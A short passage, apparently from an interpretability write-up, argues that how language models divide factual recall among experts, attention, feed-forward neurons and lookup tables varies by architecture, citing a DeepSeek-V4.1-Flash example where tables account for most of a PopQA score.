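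The preference also depends on what else the model contains. One model answered TriviaQA questions from its experts, while another of the same size depended largely on lookup tables for the same questions. We therefore can't infer from measurements of GPT-2 or Llama how a newer design divides work among its components. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a search for little-known facts that covered only attention heads and feed-forward neurons would miss the tables that account for 70% of the model's PopQA score.
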